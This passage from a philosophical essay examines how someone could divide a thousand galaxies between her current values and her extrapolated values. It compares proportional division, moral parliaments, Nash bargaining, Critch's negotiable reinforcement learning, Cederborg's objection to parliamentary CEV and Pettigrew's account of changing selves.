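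It also doesn't cover choices that Mara can't divide. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of a runaway trolley that will kill two people unless someone pushes George, who is wearing a heavy backpack, into its path. A person with a credence of 0.1 in a theory that requires pushing George and 0.9 in one that forbids it can't split the decision in those proportions. Lloyd suggests a lottery in which each view's chance of deciding equals its credence. For a collection of indivisible things, he would hold a separate lottery for each. If Mara did this for all 1,000 galaxies, her extrapolated values would get 800, give or take about 13, which is close to an ordinary division. A lottery over a single choice can't come that close, and George would have a 10% chance of dying. One of the three co-authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They also consider doing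 whatever has the greatest chance of winning the lottery, which would spare George.

For most of Mara's share this hardly matters, because 1,000 galaxies are easy to divide. But she may also have to decide whether to ban cruelty throughout her share, or whether to go through the extrapolation herself and risk losing her love of home. She can't work out from credences of 0.8 and 0.2 how to divide a decision like that, and she might reasonably refuse to leave it to a lottery.

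The most serious objection is that proportional division can select an option that every view ranks last. This happens in Mining Safari, the case of the giraffes and canaries in the flooded mine. In that case, Peter Singer's utilitarianism counts all the animals equally, and Shelly Kagan's hierarchical view counts canaries for less.

| Use of the bricks | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
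| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

If each view controls half the bricks and blocks the shaft it prefers, debris washes into both and all the animals die. Tossing a coin to choose a shaft is much better, with an expected 15 points by Singer's view and 7.5 by Kagan's, but blocking neither is better still by both. (The third row seems to contain a slip. Blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries, which should score 18 and 9. With those figures it also has the highest expected choiceworthiness, 13.5 against 12.5 for saving the canaries.)

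In a draft of their paper, Kaczmarek and colleagues treated this disaster as a direct consequence of proportional division. In the published version, they blame an overly literal reading that takes the bricks as the resource to divide. In both versions, they say the problem arises because the rule ignores how the views' separate choices combine. They fix it by letting the views bargain, which leads to blocking neither shaft.

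Mara would face the same problem if both of her projects needed a minimum size. Suppose the mirrors do nothing unless they fill at least 900 galaxies, and the towns belong to a civilization that collapses with fewer than 300. Giving 800 galaxies to mirrors and 200 to towns would then waste all of them by both sets of values. Towns probably need far fewer galaxies than that, and distant galaxies interfere with each other much less than two shafts in one mine do. But nobody can tell Mara whether 800 galaxies of mirrors are worth 80% as much as 1,000, or nothing. She would need to know at least that much about what her extrapolated values require before dividing the galaxies by credence.

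## Setting the weights by parliament and bargaining

Several philosophers have proposed using credences to divide influence, rather than galaxies, among different views, and letting imagined representatives of each view negotiate over what to do. If one representative cared only about towns and another only about mirrors, they would never agree to a division that wasted all 1,000 galaxies, as proportional division can.

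### The moral parliament

In *Moral uncertainty towards a solution*, a blog post about joint work with Toby Ord, Bostrom (2009) imagines a parliament to which each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and one should do whatever they decide. Suppose someone has 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. The egoists would win on most issues, but the utilitarians could trade away their influence on those issues to win the few they care about most. The person might live selfishly except for donating some of their income to existential risk research.

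Under ordinary majority voting this bargain would never happen, because 90 egoists need nothing from 10 utilitarians. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that a lottery will settle each vote, so that an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. This belief gives even a small bloc something to bargain with. In fact the option with the most votes always wins, though the delegates never find out, so the person never has to act on an option that hardly any delegates supported.

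Newberry and Ord (2021) worked this out in more detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. In their main example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a view that counts only human welfare and favours the pie, because she would enjoy it most. She has 30% in a view that counts pigs but not clams and favours the linguine, and 10% in a view that counts all animals and favours the curry. She has the remaining 20% in an absolute ban on pork, which permits either of the other dishes. My Favourite Theory selects the pie, and My Favourite Option selects the linguine, which is permissible on views with half of her credence.

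In a parliament of 100, the 60 delegates who strongly object to the pie would offer deals to stop others voting for it, and the 10 who object to eating clams would do the same with the linguine. No delegate strongly objects to the curry, so Newberry and Ord think it would probably win, though few delegates would have chosen it first.

### A negotiation over the galaxies

Mara's credences are still 0.2 for her current values and 0.8 for her extrapolated ones, so her parliament has 20 town delegates and 80 mirror delegates. Suppose her current values saturate at a scale of one galaxy and her extrapolated values are linear.

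If the delegates vote without bargaining, 20 vote to fill the share with towns and 80 vote to fill it with mirrors. The mirror delegates believe this leaves them a 20% chance of losing everything, so they expect 800 galaxies of mirrors on average. They would therefore accept reserving any amount under 200 galaxies for towns. The town delegates believe they have a 20% chance of complete satisfaction and an 80% chance of nothing. A guaranteed reserve of 0.22 galaxies is as good for them as that gamble, so they would accept anything larger.

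The town delegates might start by asking for 150 galaxies. The mirror delegates could reply that ten would satisfy the town delegates almost completely, and offer one. The town delegates could refuse, and point out that the mirror delegates have far more to lose from a vote without a deal. If they settle on six, all 100 delegates vote for six, and their mistake about the lottery no longer affects the result.

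The true voting rule does matter if the delegates can't reach a deal. Suppose Mara's current values are linear too. A 20% chance of 1,000 galaxies is worth as much to the town delegates as a certain 200, and no way of dividing the galaxies is better for both sides than the lottery. Unless the delegates dislike risk, they have no reason to compromise. Each side votes for its favourite, and the true rule gives every galaxy to the mirrors. So this parliament protects current values that saturate, but it can leave linear ones with nothing, even though proportional division would give them 200 galaxies.

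A parliament could also seat several extrapolated Maras. A comment on the forum post *Polymath-style attack on the parliamentary model for moral uncertainty* describes a paper that has different versions of a person vote and trade in a parliament, and argues that this avoids some of Sobel's objections. But once there are three blocs, majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a third of the delegates rank towns above mirrors above forests, a third rank mirrors above forests above towns, and a third rank forests above towns above mirrors. Two-thirds then prefer towns to mirrors, two-thirds prefer mirrors to forests, and two-thirds prefer forests to towns.

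Newberry and Ord call such circles a major theoretical defect. They add that a parliament deciding one issue at a time can choose a series of actions that is worse, according to every theory, than another available series. If Mara's delegates voted separately on each whole galaxy, without trading between votes, the mirror delegates would win all 1,000. A single vote on the whole share lets the delegates agree on a reserve. Newberry and Ord note that the defect shrinks as the parliament considers more decisions together, but its verdict becomes harder to predict.

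### Credences as bargaining power

The parliament doesn't settle where between 0.22 and 200 galaxies the delegates would end up. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, get a definite answer by using the Nash bargaining solution, the standard rule in economics for predicting or recommending an agreement. It compares each possible agreement with a disagreement point, or default, which is what each side gets if bargaining fails. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be how well an agreement does by Mara's current and extrapolated values, and let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be how well the default does. If *p* is her credence in following her current values, the solution is the agreement that maximizes

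(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p* × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^(1 − *p*).

The exponents turn credence into bargaining power. Raising *p* moves the agreement towards towns, and when *p* is 0.5 the rule maximizes the product of the two gains. Multiplying every score in one set of values by a million doesn't change the agreement, because it multiplies every possible product by the same factor. So an extrapolated self can't get more galaxies by claiming that the stakes are enormous, and Mara doesn't need a common scale for the two sets of values.

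Suppose both sets of values are linear and the default is that nobody builds anything. If *x* galaxies go to towns, Mara maximizes *x*^*p* × (1000 − *x*)^(1 − *p*). Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives *p*/*x* = (1 − *p*)/(1000 − *x*), so *x* = 1,000*p*. A power of 0.2 gives a reserve of 200 galaxies. This matches proportional division, but here the reserve results from a bargain rather than an initial entitlement. Neither side can end up with nothing, because that would make the product zero.

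The Nash solution also uses the hybrid Project B when it is available. With the same default, it puts all 1,000 galaxies into B if *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8, as Mara does when she maximizes a weighted sum. At 0.85, maximizing the weighted sum scores zero by her extrapolated values. The Nash solution instead moves 250 galaxies to ordinary towns and leaves 750 in B. This split scores 8,500 points by her current values and 6,000 by her extrapolated ones.

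In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively ranked their own proposal below at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. In the published version (2024), they call it an open question which of the two is better.

### When the talks fail

In wage or diplomatic negotiations, there is usually a fact about what happens if the parties don't reach a deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that there is no obvious equivalent for theories inside one person's head, so someone has to choose a default. They suggest several options. Each side could get the worst available result by its own standards, a lottery weighted by credence could pick one side to dictate the outcome, or the default could be something outside the dispute, such as doing nothing.

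The choice matters a great deal if Mara's current values saturate. With a saturation scale of one galaxy, equal bargaining power and a default of zero for both sides, she maximizes (1 − e^(−*x*))(1000 − *x*), and the best reserve is about 6.9 galaxies. Her earlier formula gave almost exactly the same reserve at equal weights. The table shows the reserve for towns, in galaxies, under other defaults and levels of bargaining power.

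| If there is no agreement | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side gets anything | 5.5 | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| A lottery weighted by *p* gives one side everything | 4.1 | 6.9 | 9.7 |
| Each side keeps 500 galaxies | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Each side keeps galaxies in proportion to *p* | 200 | 500 | 800 |
| The present Mara keeps everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the top two rows, raising *p* from 0.2 to 0.8 adds only a few galaxies. Changing either row's default to 500 galaxies each adds more than 490. The default is the assumption that matters most, and people could easily miss it while arguing about Mara's credences.

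The reserve stays at 500 in the third row because the 500th galaxy of towns is still worth a tiny amount by her current values. Any agreement that takes it away makes the outcome worse by those values, however much good the galaxy would do as mirrors. If ten galaxies satisfied her current values completely, the negotiator for those values would lose nothing by giving up the other 490, but would still have no reason to.

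In a similar case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, George is torn between common-sense morality, which lets him spend his savings on his dream car, and a view that requires him to donate the money for malaria nets. The representative of common-sense morality neither loses nor gains anything by giving her part of the savings to charity. Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that it would be appropriate for George to donate either everything or only the part that belongs to the demanding view. By the same reasoning, Mara could reserve either ten galaxies or 500.

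The negotiator for her extrapolated values could also offer something other than galaxies. Mara might want a promise that she will never have to go through the extrapolation herself, so that she keeps her love of home. If this promise is worth 1% of complete satisfaction by her current values, she could accept it along with 4.6 galaxies and be as well off as she was with 500. That would free about 495 galaxies for mirrors, and the two sides could share the gain by leaving her a few more than 4.6.

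By default, Mara keeps all 1,000 galaxies if she never makes a deal with her extrapolated self. But using this default as the disagreement point assumes that her current values are entitled to the whole share. A defender of extrapolated values would reject that assumption, so the default can't settle the dispute.

### Owners who trade

Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, describes a less mathematical version of the same idea, in which sub-agents much like Lloyd's owners hold a person's money and time. If the sub-agents want the same thing, they pursue it together. If their aims are unrelated, they divide the resources and each uses its share separately. If their aims conflict, they look for a trade.

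Trade can help even when a choice can't be divided. In one of Plant's cases, a person has 40% credence that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and 60% credence that it is permissible. Dividing the meal in those proportions would satisfy neither sub-agent. Plant suggests that the sub-agent who permits meat would agree to a salad in return for something it cares about more, perhaps extra charity work. As the larger sub-agent, it could insist on meat, but it would then get no cooperation when it needed some later. Mara's choice about undergoing extrapolation has the same structure, and one side could offer the other some of her surplus galaxies in return for its agreement.

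Plant thinks a rich sub-agent may refuse to trade with a poor one. If one has £1,000 for saving lives and the other has £1 for reducing the population, the first might prefer to let the second cancel a little of its work. But both would gain if each moved just £1 to poverty relief, which both consider nearly as good as their own favourite. So a sub-agent with little credence can still have enough to make a small bargain.

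Kaczmarek and colleagues make this kind of account more exact. Their default is proportional division, and the sides agree to whatever maximizes the product of their gains over that default. For example, Jane is equally torn between a view that favours creating happy people and one that opposes creating anyone. Giving her whole fortune to a fertility charity is worth 10 points on the first view and −10 on the second, and giving it to a contraception charity has the opposite scores. Giving it to a malaria net charity is worth 3 on both. If each view's representative spends half the fortune on its favourite charity, the effects cancel out and both views score 0. The bargaining solution gives everything to malaria nets.

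With credences of 0.8 and 0.2, the same rule puts 625 of Mara's galaxies into the hybrid and 375 into mirrors, as Lloyd's rule did. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use credences as exponents, but Kaczmarek and colleagues don't, and they consider the difference unimportant for their purposes. In Mara's case, though, using her credences both to set the default and as exponents would put only 400 galaxies into the hybrid, 225 fewer. That looks like counting the credences twice, so someone who starts from proportional division has good reason to leave out the exponents.

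The results of all these accounts depend on how many choices the sides negotiate at once. In a case from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt that Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and also whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. She is evenly split between total utilitarianism, which cares much more about the donation, and common-sense morality, which cares much more about not killing. If the two sides bargain over both choices together, each wins the one it cares about more, so Jenny kills nobody and gives the money to preventing extinction. If they bargain over each choice separately, they have nothing to trade, and the solution is a coin toss both times.

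Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think any cut-off short of a person's whole life is arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the sides should bargain over every plan the person is able to decide on now. On this view, Mara should settle the size of the reserve and the question of whether to undergo extrapolation together, since she can easily do so. She can't yet choose a detailed plan for a million years of mirrors, so that would have to wait.

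Plant also worries that bargaining makes moral learning look like a contest. In Plant's example, a philanthropist has 40% credence in one theory and 60% in another, and expects more study to bring both to 50%. The second theory's sub-agent would oppose the study because it would lose resources, and the first theory's would welcome it. (Plant's text has these reversed.) Mara's current values might likewise lose if she reflects at all. But if she already knows which way her credences will move, she has a reason to move them now, and the puzzle mostly disappears. When she doesn't know, both sub-agents should welcome good study, for the same reason that both of Lloyd's owners would agree to consult the oracle.

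### Bets between the two sides

The negotiators so far have disagreed only about values. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two parties who also disagree about facts and who build a machine to act for both of them. Critch asks which policies are efficient. A policy is efficient if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, with each party judging by its own beliefs.

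In Critch's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets 30 points from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20 points. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 27. Critch proves that a robot maximizing any fixed weighted sum of their interests can't follow this better policy.

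An efficient policy starts with a weight for each party and multiplies it by the probability that party gave to what the machine then observes. Priority therefore shifts towards the party whose predictions come true. The parties would choose this in advance because each expects its own predictions to be more accurate.

Mara's split could use conditional weights of this kind. Suppose someone will run two versions of the extrapolation procedure and compare the results. The negotiator for her current values thinks there is a 30% chance the results will agree, and the negotiator for her extrapolated values thinks there is a 90% chance. Both start with a weight of 0.5. If the results agree, the weight on her current values becomes 0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9), or 0.25. If the results differ, it becomes 0.875.

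If both sets of values are linear, the side with the larger weight gets everything. The current-values negotiator expects 700 galaxies from this deal and the other expects 900, so both prefer it to 500 each. If each side instead had logarithmic returns, meaning that every doubling of its galaxies was worth the same, the galaxies would be divided in proportion to the weights. Towns would get 250 if the results agreed and 875 if they differed. But if her current values saturate at one galaxy, the best reserve is 5.8 galaxies in one case and 8.9 in the other, so the bet is hardly worth making.

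Critch assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still doesn't change its mind. That assumption is strange when the parties are a person and a much better-informed version of herself. If the present Mara learned that her extrapolated self expected the procedures to agree, she would probably expect it too, and the two would have nothing left to bet on. Critch recognizes the general problem and suggests that parties might trade some control for information.

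The shift could also go further than Mara wants. If her extrapolated side gives three times as much probability as her current side does to what actually happens in each of five observations, the odds in its favour rise from even to 243 to 1. This doesn't show that its values are correct, because someone can be excellent at predicting the results of an experiment and have terrible values. It might still feel like a moral discovery, and Critch suggests that people who seem to find answers to moral questions by observing the world may be following a process like this. Mara should accept conditional weights only if she likes the bet or if the observation bears on which values she should follow, as the comparison of procedures might.

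She can't choose the starting weights or the default from Critch's result alone. Giving one party everything forever is efficient too, so both choices still need some other justification.

### Delegates who want to do harm

Arbital's account of coherent extrapolated volition suggested using a parliament to combine the extrapolated wishes of all humanity. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, found that such a parliament would reward people who want to hurt others. A few fanatics might sincerely want everyone else to suffer as much as possible. All the delegates, including theirs, believe that even a few votes for the worst punishment have some chance of winning. To avoid that risk, nearly all of them would vote for a lesser punishment that the fanatics would accept instead, and that could still be horrific.

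Yudkowsky agrees in a note on Arbital, which a commenter quotes under Cederborg's post. He supposes that 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. By everyone else's standards, a lottery that picks a random dictator is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing, so they would give up the entire future to avoid it. Yudkowsky considers this more than enough reason not to use a random dictator as the default.

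One commenter replied that true fanatics are rare, and that probably nobody would still want eternal torture after reflecting. Cederborg answered that even in a population without religious fanatics, the advantage would go to whoever remained most determined to hurt others. Both could be right, since the size of the problem depends on how much people still want to hurt others after reflecting, but the most determined would have the advantage in any population.

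Mara is only one person, but she could have the same problem. If her current values include a grudge, a parliament would give it a seat before she had reflected on it. Or one of her 100 delegates might represent a failed extrapolation, a version of Mara who despised her old attachments and wanted to fill galaxies with tormented townspeople. If the other delegates thought each such galaxy was 100 times as bad as one of their own was good, Yudkowsky's arithmetic would apply to her unchanged.

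Giving every side its own galaxies wouldn't protect her either. The hostile delegate would own ten galaxies, and the harm done there would outweigh the good done in the other 990. A default in which nobody builds anything removes the threat, but it gives the hostile delegate a veto if that delegate prefers empty galaxies to happy towns.

Cederborg's remedy is to ignore any preference about a person unless it expresses concern for that person's wellbeing or the person approves of counting it. This rule would protect the townspeople, but it wouldn't protect one set of Mara's values from the other, because her delegates aren't separate people. Mara can also refuse to seat a delegate without disenfranchising anybody, which a parliament of humanity can't do. But she has to recognize the hostile delegate first, which is easy if it represents a grudge she already regrets and much harder if it represents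 extrapolated values she can't understand.

### Which compromises people find fair

Philosophers have mostly defended these rules with their intuitions about cases. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested the intuitions of adults in the United States. Participants imagined a health department choosing between three proposals that would affect three equally large groups, and picked the best compromise. The study concentrated on cases where adding the groups' benefits favours one proposal and multiplying them, as the Nash solution does, favours another.

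In one comparison, a proposal cuts the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and by $101 for each of two others, while another cuts it by $51 for all three. The first proposal has a larger sum of savings (203 against 153), but the second has a much larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

When the two rules disagreed, participants who saw only the numbers chose the proposal with the largest product in 116 of 216 answers and the one with the largest sum in 37. Participants who also saw charts chose the largest product in between 145 and 165 of 216 answers, depending on the chart. The charts seem to have helped people understand the task. Without charts, only 56 of 132 answers were right when both rules favoured the same proposal, not much better than guessing among three options.

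Moore and colleagues also compared the product with rules that subtract a penalty for inequality from the sum, and with a rule based only on the worst-off group. When the rules gave different results, participants preferred the product to each alternative, so they weren't simply choosing the most equal outcome.

This is good evidence that people dislike compromises that leave one group with almost nothing. It is weaker evidence about Mara, because the losing side in her case is a set of values, not a group of patients. Moore and colleagues say the same mathematics applies to conflicting preferences within one person, though its assumptions may not. The groups in the main study also had equal power and started from the same low baseline, so participants never had to say whether a side that already held 500 galaxies should keep them.

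## Whether moral-uncertainty methods fit one person's two sets of values

Credences, parliaments and bargaining rules all treat Mara's current and extrapolated values as rivals, like utilitarianism and common-sense morality. But her current values may be a guess about her extrapolated ones, whereas utilitarianism isn't a guess about what common-sense morality requires. If her current values are such a guess, they shouldn't get separate votes or galaxies.

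### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose Mara is certain that her extrapolated values settle what is right for her, but she doesn't know what they are. If she ignored her present feelings, she would think it 10% likely that her extrapolated values favour towns. She loves towns so much that she raises this to 30%. She sets up a parliament with 20 delegates for her current values, who all support towns, and 80 for her extrapolated values. She divides the 80 according to her estimate, so 24 of them support towns. Towns now have 44 of the 100 votes, 14 more than the evidence justifies, because she has counted her present feelings twice.

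If someone then runs the procedure and it favours mirrors, her current values are no longer useful evidence. Averaging them with the result would be like working out a long sum and then averaging the answer with your first estimate.

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018), a book about how to decide when your values may change, discusses an example that shows why weighing evidence differs from counting votes. Ten people judge a series of claims. Each time, nine are right and one is wrong, and nobody can predict who will be wrong, so each person is right 90% of the time. If you are 90% sure of a claim and a randomly chosen colleague disagrees, you should drop to 50%. If the colleague agrees, you should rise to 100%, even though the average of your two opinions is still 90%. The calculation would be the same if the other nine people were your own future selves.

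Pettigrew considers a theory that treats all changes of value as changes in a person's best estimate of the one correct set of values. On this theory, the values of the person's other selves matter only as evidence about that correct set. He rejects the theory because it requires an implausibly strong belief in objective values. But an idealizing subjectivist can reach the same position without that belief, by treating Mara's values as estimates of what the idealized Mara would want.

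Mara could also make the opposite mistake and count her extrapolated values twice. Suppose her current values already tell her to let a wiser self direct 30% of whatever she controls. If she splits the share equally, 150 of the 500 galaxies for her current values go to her extrapolated values, which end up with 650. Pettigrew responds to a similar objection, that a person's present values already include how much they care about the values they hold at other times. He separates what each self values from the combined values that should guide a decision. Mara could likewise treat her wish to consult a wiser self as a reason for the split, and ignore it when deciding how to use the current sub-share.

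### Three kinds of doubt

A defender of the split can reply that Mara isn't certain her extrapolated values settle anything. In *Moral uncertainty and moral realism are in tension*, Gloor proposes replacing moral uncertainty with more specific concepts, including uncertainty about one's idealized values, values that are under-defined, and uncertainty about whether moral realism is true. Mara's doubts need to be sorted the same way, because only some of them support a reserve.

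Mara may doubt that extrapolation has any authority over her. Suppose she has a credence of 0.8 that it does and 0.2 that her current values are the right standard. The probability that towns are the best use of the galaxies is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.44. The faulty parliament gave the same figure, but here it involves no mistake, because 0.2 is the chance that her current values are the standard and 0.3 is how strongly they support towns if they are only evidence. So the double-counting objection succeeds only against someone who has no doubt about extrapolation's authority. Doubt about that authority does support a reserve, and learning more about what the extrapolated Mara wants wouldn't remove the doubt.

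Mara may instead accept that some extrapolation has authority but doubt this procedure is the right one. Perhaps it consists of reading arguments, and she suspects that living among strangers for ten years would teach her more. Her alternative is then the second procedure, so she has no reason to fall back on her current values. She should compare the two procedures, or wait until she can. If nothing could ever settle which is better, because her values are under-defined, she could divide the galaxies between the two results. Her current values also help her choose a procedure. If she has already used them to rule out every procedure that would end her love of home, a reserve would protect that love a second time.

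Third, she might doubt that anyone will run the procedure properly. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms and knows that in ten minutes he will feel sure he is floating in outer space. That is no reason for him to believe it now. Similarly, the values of a corrupted Mara are no evidence of what a proper extrapolation would have produced.

But better checks may work better than a reserve. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the procedure fails unnoticed and wastes every galaxy it controls, and that by Mara's properly extrapolated values a galaxy of towns is worth a tenth of a galaxy of mirrors. With no reserve, she can expect the value of 900 galaxies of mirrors. If she reserves 50 galaxies for towns, this falls to 860. If she instead uses 20 galaxies for checks that halve the risk, it rises to 931. A reserve helps only if the first few galaxies of towns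 are worth much more than the later ones. Even then, the reserve serves her extrapolated values, with her current values used only as the best available estimate of them.

### A person as a series of selves

Mara could also give weight to both sets of values because both are hers, without asking which is correct. Pettigrew develops a theory of this kind. He compares a person to a university, a single institution made up of different people at different times. The present self is like the university's chief executive, who decides on behalf of past, present and future members.

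One of his examples is Aneri, who is choosing between joining the police and working in conservation. On a scale that all her selves share, she currently gives life as a police officer a 3 and life as a conservation officer a 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and will then give police life a 10. Her values won't change if she chooses conservation. If her present self has weight *α* and her future self has the rest, the police job scores 3*α* + 10(1 − *α*). She should join the police if this is more than 5, which is true when *α* is less than 5/7.

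In general, a person should choose the option *a* with the highest value of

*V*(*a*) = Σₛ *P*(*s* given *a*) × Σᵢ *α*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*s*).

Here *s* is a way things might turn out, *P* is the probability the present self gives it, *U*ᵢ(*s*) is how good it is according to self *i*, and *α*ᵢ is that self's weight, which can differ from one outcome to another. The formula uses only the present self's beliefs because those should already take account of any evidence about the world that other selves' beliefs provide. Pettigrew averages the selves' values because they have no shared target, as beliefs do in the facts about the world.

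Pettigrew thinks rationality places few constraints on the weights given to a person's past, present and future selves, and he argues against requiring equal ones. Suppose an activist could make her society less oppressive, so that her past, present and future selves would each score her life at 4. Or she could leave society as it is and train herself to love it, for scores of 2, 2 and 10. With equal weights, the second option scores higher, 14 to 12. Pettigrew finds this monstrous, and suggests giving more weight to selves with stronger connections to the present one. These connections might include shared memories and beliefs, similar values, or sacrifices one self made that benefited the other.

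Pettigrew thinks a self that has justly benefited from an earlier self's sacrifice should give some weight to what the earlier self wanted. Suppose the present Mara, who wants towns, gives up 990 galaxies so that a later Mara can do whatever she likes with them. The later Mara has a reason to build some towns, even if she no longer cares about towns. But Pettigrew doesn't count an action as a sacrifice if the person expects compensation. If Mara gives up the galaxies in exchange for a promise of towns, the later Mara may have to keep the promise, but she doesn't owe anything for a sacrifice.

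### Comparing scores between selves

The theory needs a scale that all the selves share. Mara's formula for the best reserve creates one by scoring the best use of the whole share as 1 under each set of values. Pettigrew rejects a similar rule that scores each person's worst outcome as 0 and their best as 1. He imagines Kimmy, who keeps thinking of better ways the world could be. Each new best outcome scores 1 and lowers the scores of the outcomes below it, including her actual life, even though her life hasn't become worse. An extrapolated Mara with a galaxy-sized brain could presumably imagine extremely good outcomes, so the rule might make her seem to care very little about ordinary ones.

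The economist John Harsanyi suggested comparing people by imagining being each of them. Pettigrew doubts that he could do this accurately even for himself as a parent. He proposes that people instead compare changes in how much they value things. Suppose Mara used to give a town with a harbour 10 points and the same town without one 8. After some reflection she likes the harbour town more, and judges that it has gained as much as the harbour used to add, so it is now worth 12. She also used to give a garden 4 points and a meadow 5, and now likes the garden less by the amount that separated them, so it is now worth 3. These two comparisons are enough to put her old and new scores on the same scale.

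After ten years of reflection, Mara could probably make these judgments, because she would remember what she used to care about. It is much less clear whether a mind the size of a galaxy could make them reliably. Even if it could, the present Mara would have to trust its answer.

### Weights that fall with distance

Pettigrew takes the idea of connection from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit argued that when we care about our own futures, what matters is a combination of psychological connectedness and continuity, whatever causes them, rather than personal identity (Steuwer 2020, *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*). Two selves are connected if they directly share things like memories, beliefs and character traits. They are continuous if a chain of strongly connected selves links them, even if the two ends have little in common. So if Mara reflected for a million years, changing in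 small steps, she could remain continuous with her present self but have almost no connection to it.

Parfit thought it could be rational to care less about one's future self when the connection to that self is weaker. Suppose a near Mara, after ten years of reflection, would keep 80% of the present Mara's connection to herself, and a remote Mara would keep 20%. If weights are proportional to connection, the present Mara has a weight of 0.5, the near Mara 0.4 and the remote Mara 0.1. The table shows how many points each Mara would give to each of three uses of a galaxy.

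| Use of a galaxy | Present Mara | Near Mara | Remote Mara | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towns as Mara plans them now | 10 | 6 | 0 | 7.4 |
| Towns as the near Mara would plan them | 8 | 10 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Mirrors | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1.0 |

If Mara divided the galaxies in proportion to the weights, the three selves would get 500, 400 and 100. Pettigrew's rule instead puts all 1,000 into the near Mara's towns. The near Mara has less weight than the present Mara, but her plan wins because the present Mara likes it nearly as much as the present Mara's own plan.

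The remote Mara could still win if she cared enough. If she gave each galaxy of mirrors 100 points, the weighted average for mirrors would be 10. Pettigrew discusses this problem through the example of Fernando, who wants to commit part of his pension to charity but knows that he will want it for his children when he retires. Pettigrew doesn't think the present Fernando should give in, however strongly the retired one feels. Pettigrew's solution is that more extreme values are also more distant, so they get less weight. That works only if the weight falls at least as fast as the scores rise, and he doesn't show that it must.

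Mara can't assume that giving less weight to distant selves will leave them with little influence, because even tiny weights can add up if the reflection lasts long enough. Suppose she reflects for a million years and we count one self per year. If the weights halve every century, selves more than 1,000 years away have about 0.1% of the total weight. If the weights instead fall each year as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, those selves have 48% of the total. The second pattern may be closer to how connections fade. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher whose criticism of Parfit is discussed by Pettigrew, points out that we lose some memories within minutes and keep others for years, so connection falls quickly at first and then more slowly.

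### Selves who never exist

Pettigrew's formula gives weight only to the selves who exist in the outcome being evaluated. Aneri's future self will exist if she joins the police, but an extrapolated Mara may never exist, because someone might use a model to predict what Mara would value after reflection while the real Mara carries on as she is. If Mara never reflects, the remote Mara's weight is zero instead of 0.1.

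If Mara goes through the extrapolation herself, the remote Mara does exist and her values count. But the present Mara decides whether that happens. If she stays as she is and builds towns, every self she will ever have gives each galaxy 10 points. If she becomes the remote Mara and builds mirrors, which none of her earlier selves value, the remote Mara would have to give each galaxy more than 100 points for that to be better. A detailed simulation is a harder case because it might create a conscious Mara for a while, and she could have some claim, since Parfit allows the connection to have any cause.

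Even selves who will exist don't obviously have a claim on present decisions. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, criticizes Sobel's principle that if you will later have a reason to get something, you now have a reason to help bring it about. Sobel defends it by saying that a person's present and future concerns all belong to the same person. Shemmer replies that your birthday in ten years' time is also yours, but you don't celebrate it today. Someone with intellectual interests who will one day care only about money needn't start working now towards the fortune they will later want. Shemmer thinks future reasons sometimes count now, depending on how stable a person's attitudes to the future ought to be. But even Sobel's more generous principle applies only to reasons that someone will actually have.

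Mara could extend the theory to selves who would be connected to her if they existed, but these would include countless possible Maras, among them egoists and paperclip-lovers. Some might be more closely connected to her than the Mara who loves mirrors. Her reason for giving weight only to the Mara that one particular procedure produces would have to be that the procedure has some authority. So connection can support a share for someone Mara will become, but for a purely hypothetical self, she still has her original doubt.

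### Who sets the weights

Suppose Mara decides that both sets of values should count. The present Mara will tend to choose weights that favour her current values, and the extrapolated Mara would tend to choose weights that favour the extrapolated ones. If they combine their proposed weights, they need to decide how much each proposal counts, and they will disagree about that too.

One response is to consult Mara's preferences about her own values. But Pettigrew notes that such preferences often change along with the values. For example, someone who becomes a parent may come to love parenthood and also to approve of loving it. Asking which of these approvals they would rather have starts an infinite regress. He also sees no reason why preferences about values should take priority over the values.

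The regress can sometimes converge on its own. Suppose each Mara gives 0.9 of the weight to her own side at every level, whether the choice is between values, proposals about values, or proposals about proposals. If the present Mara's proposal has weight *w* at one level, her current values have weight 0.9*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*) at the level below. Her current values end up with a weight of about 0.55 if she has complete control ten levels up, and about 0.45 if the extrapolated Mara does. With more levels, both figures approach 0.5, so it hardly matters which Mara controls the top level.

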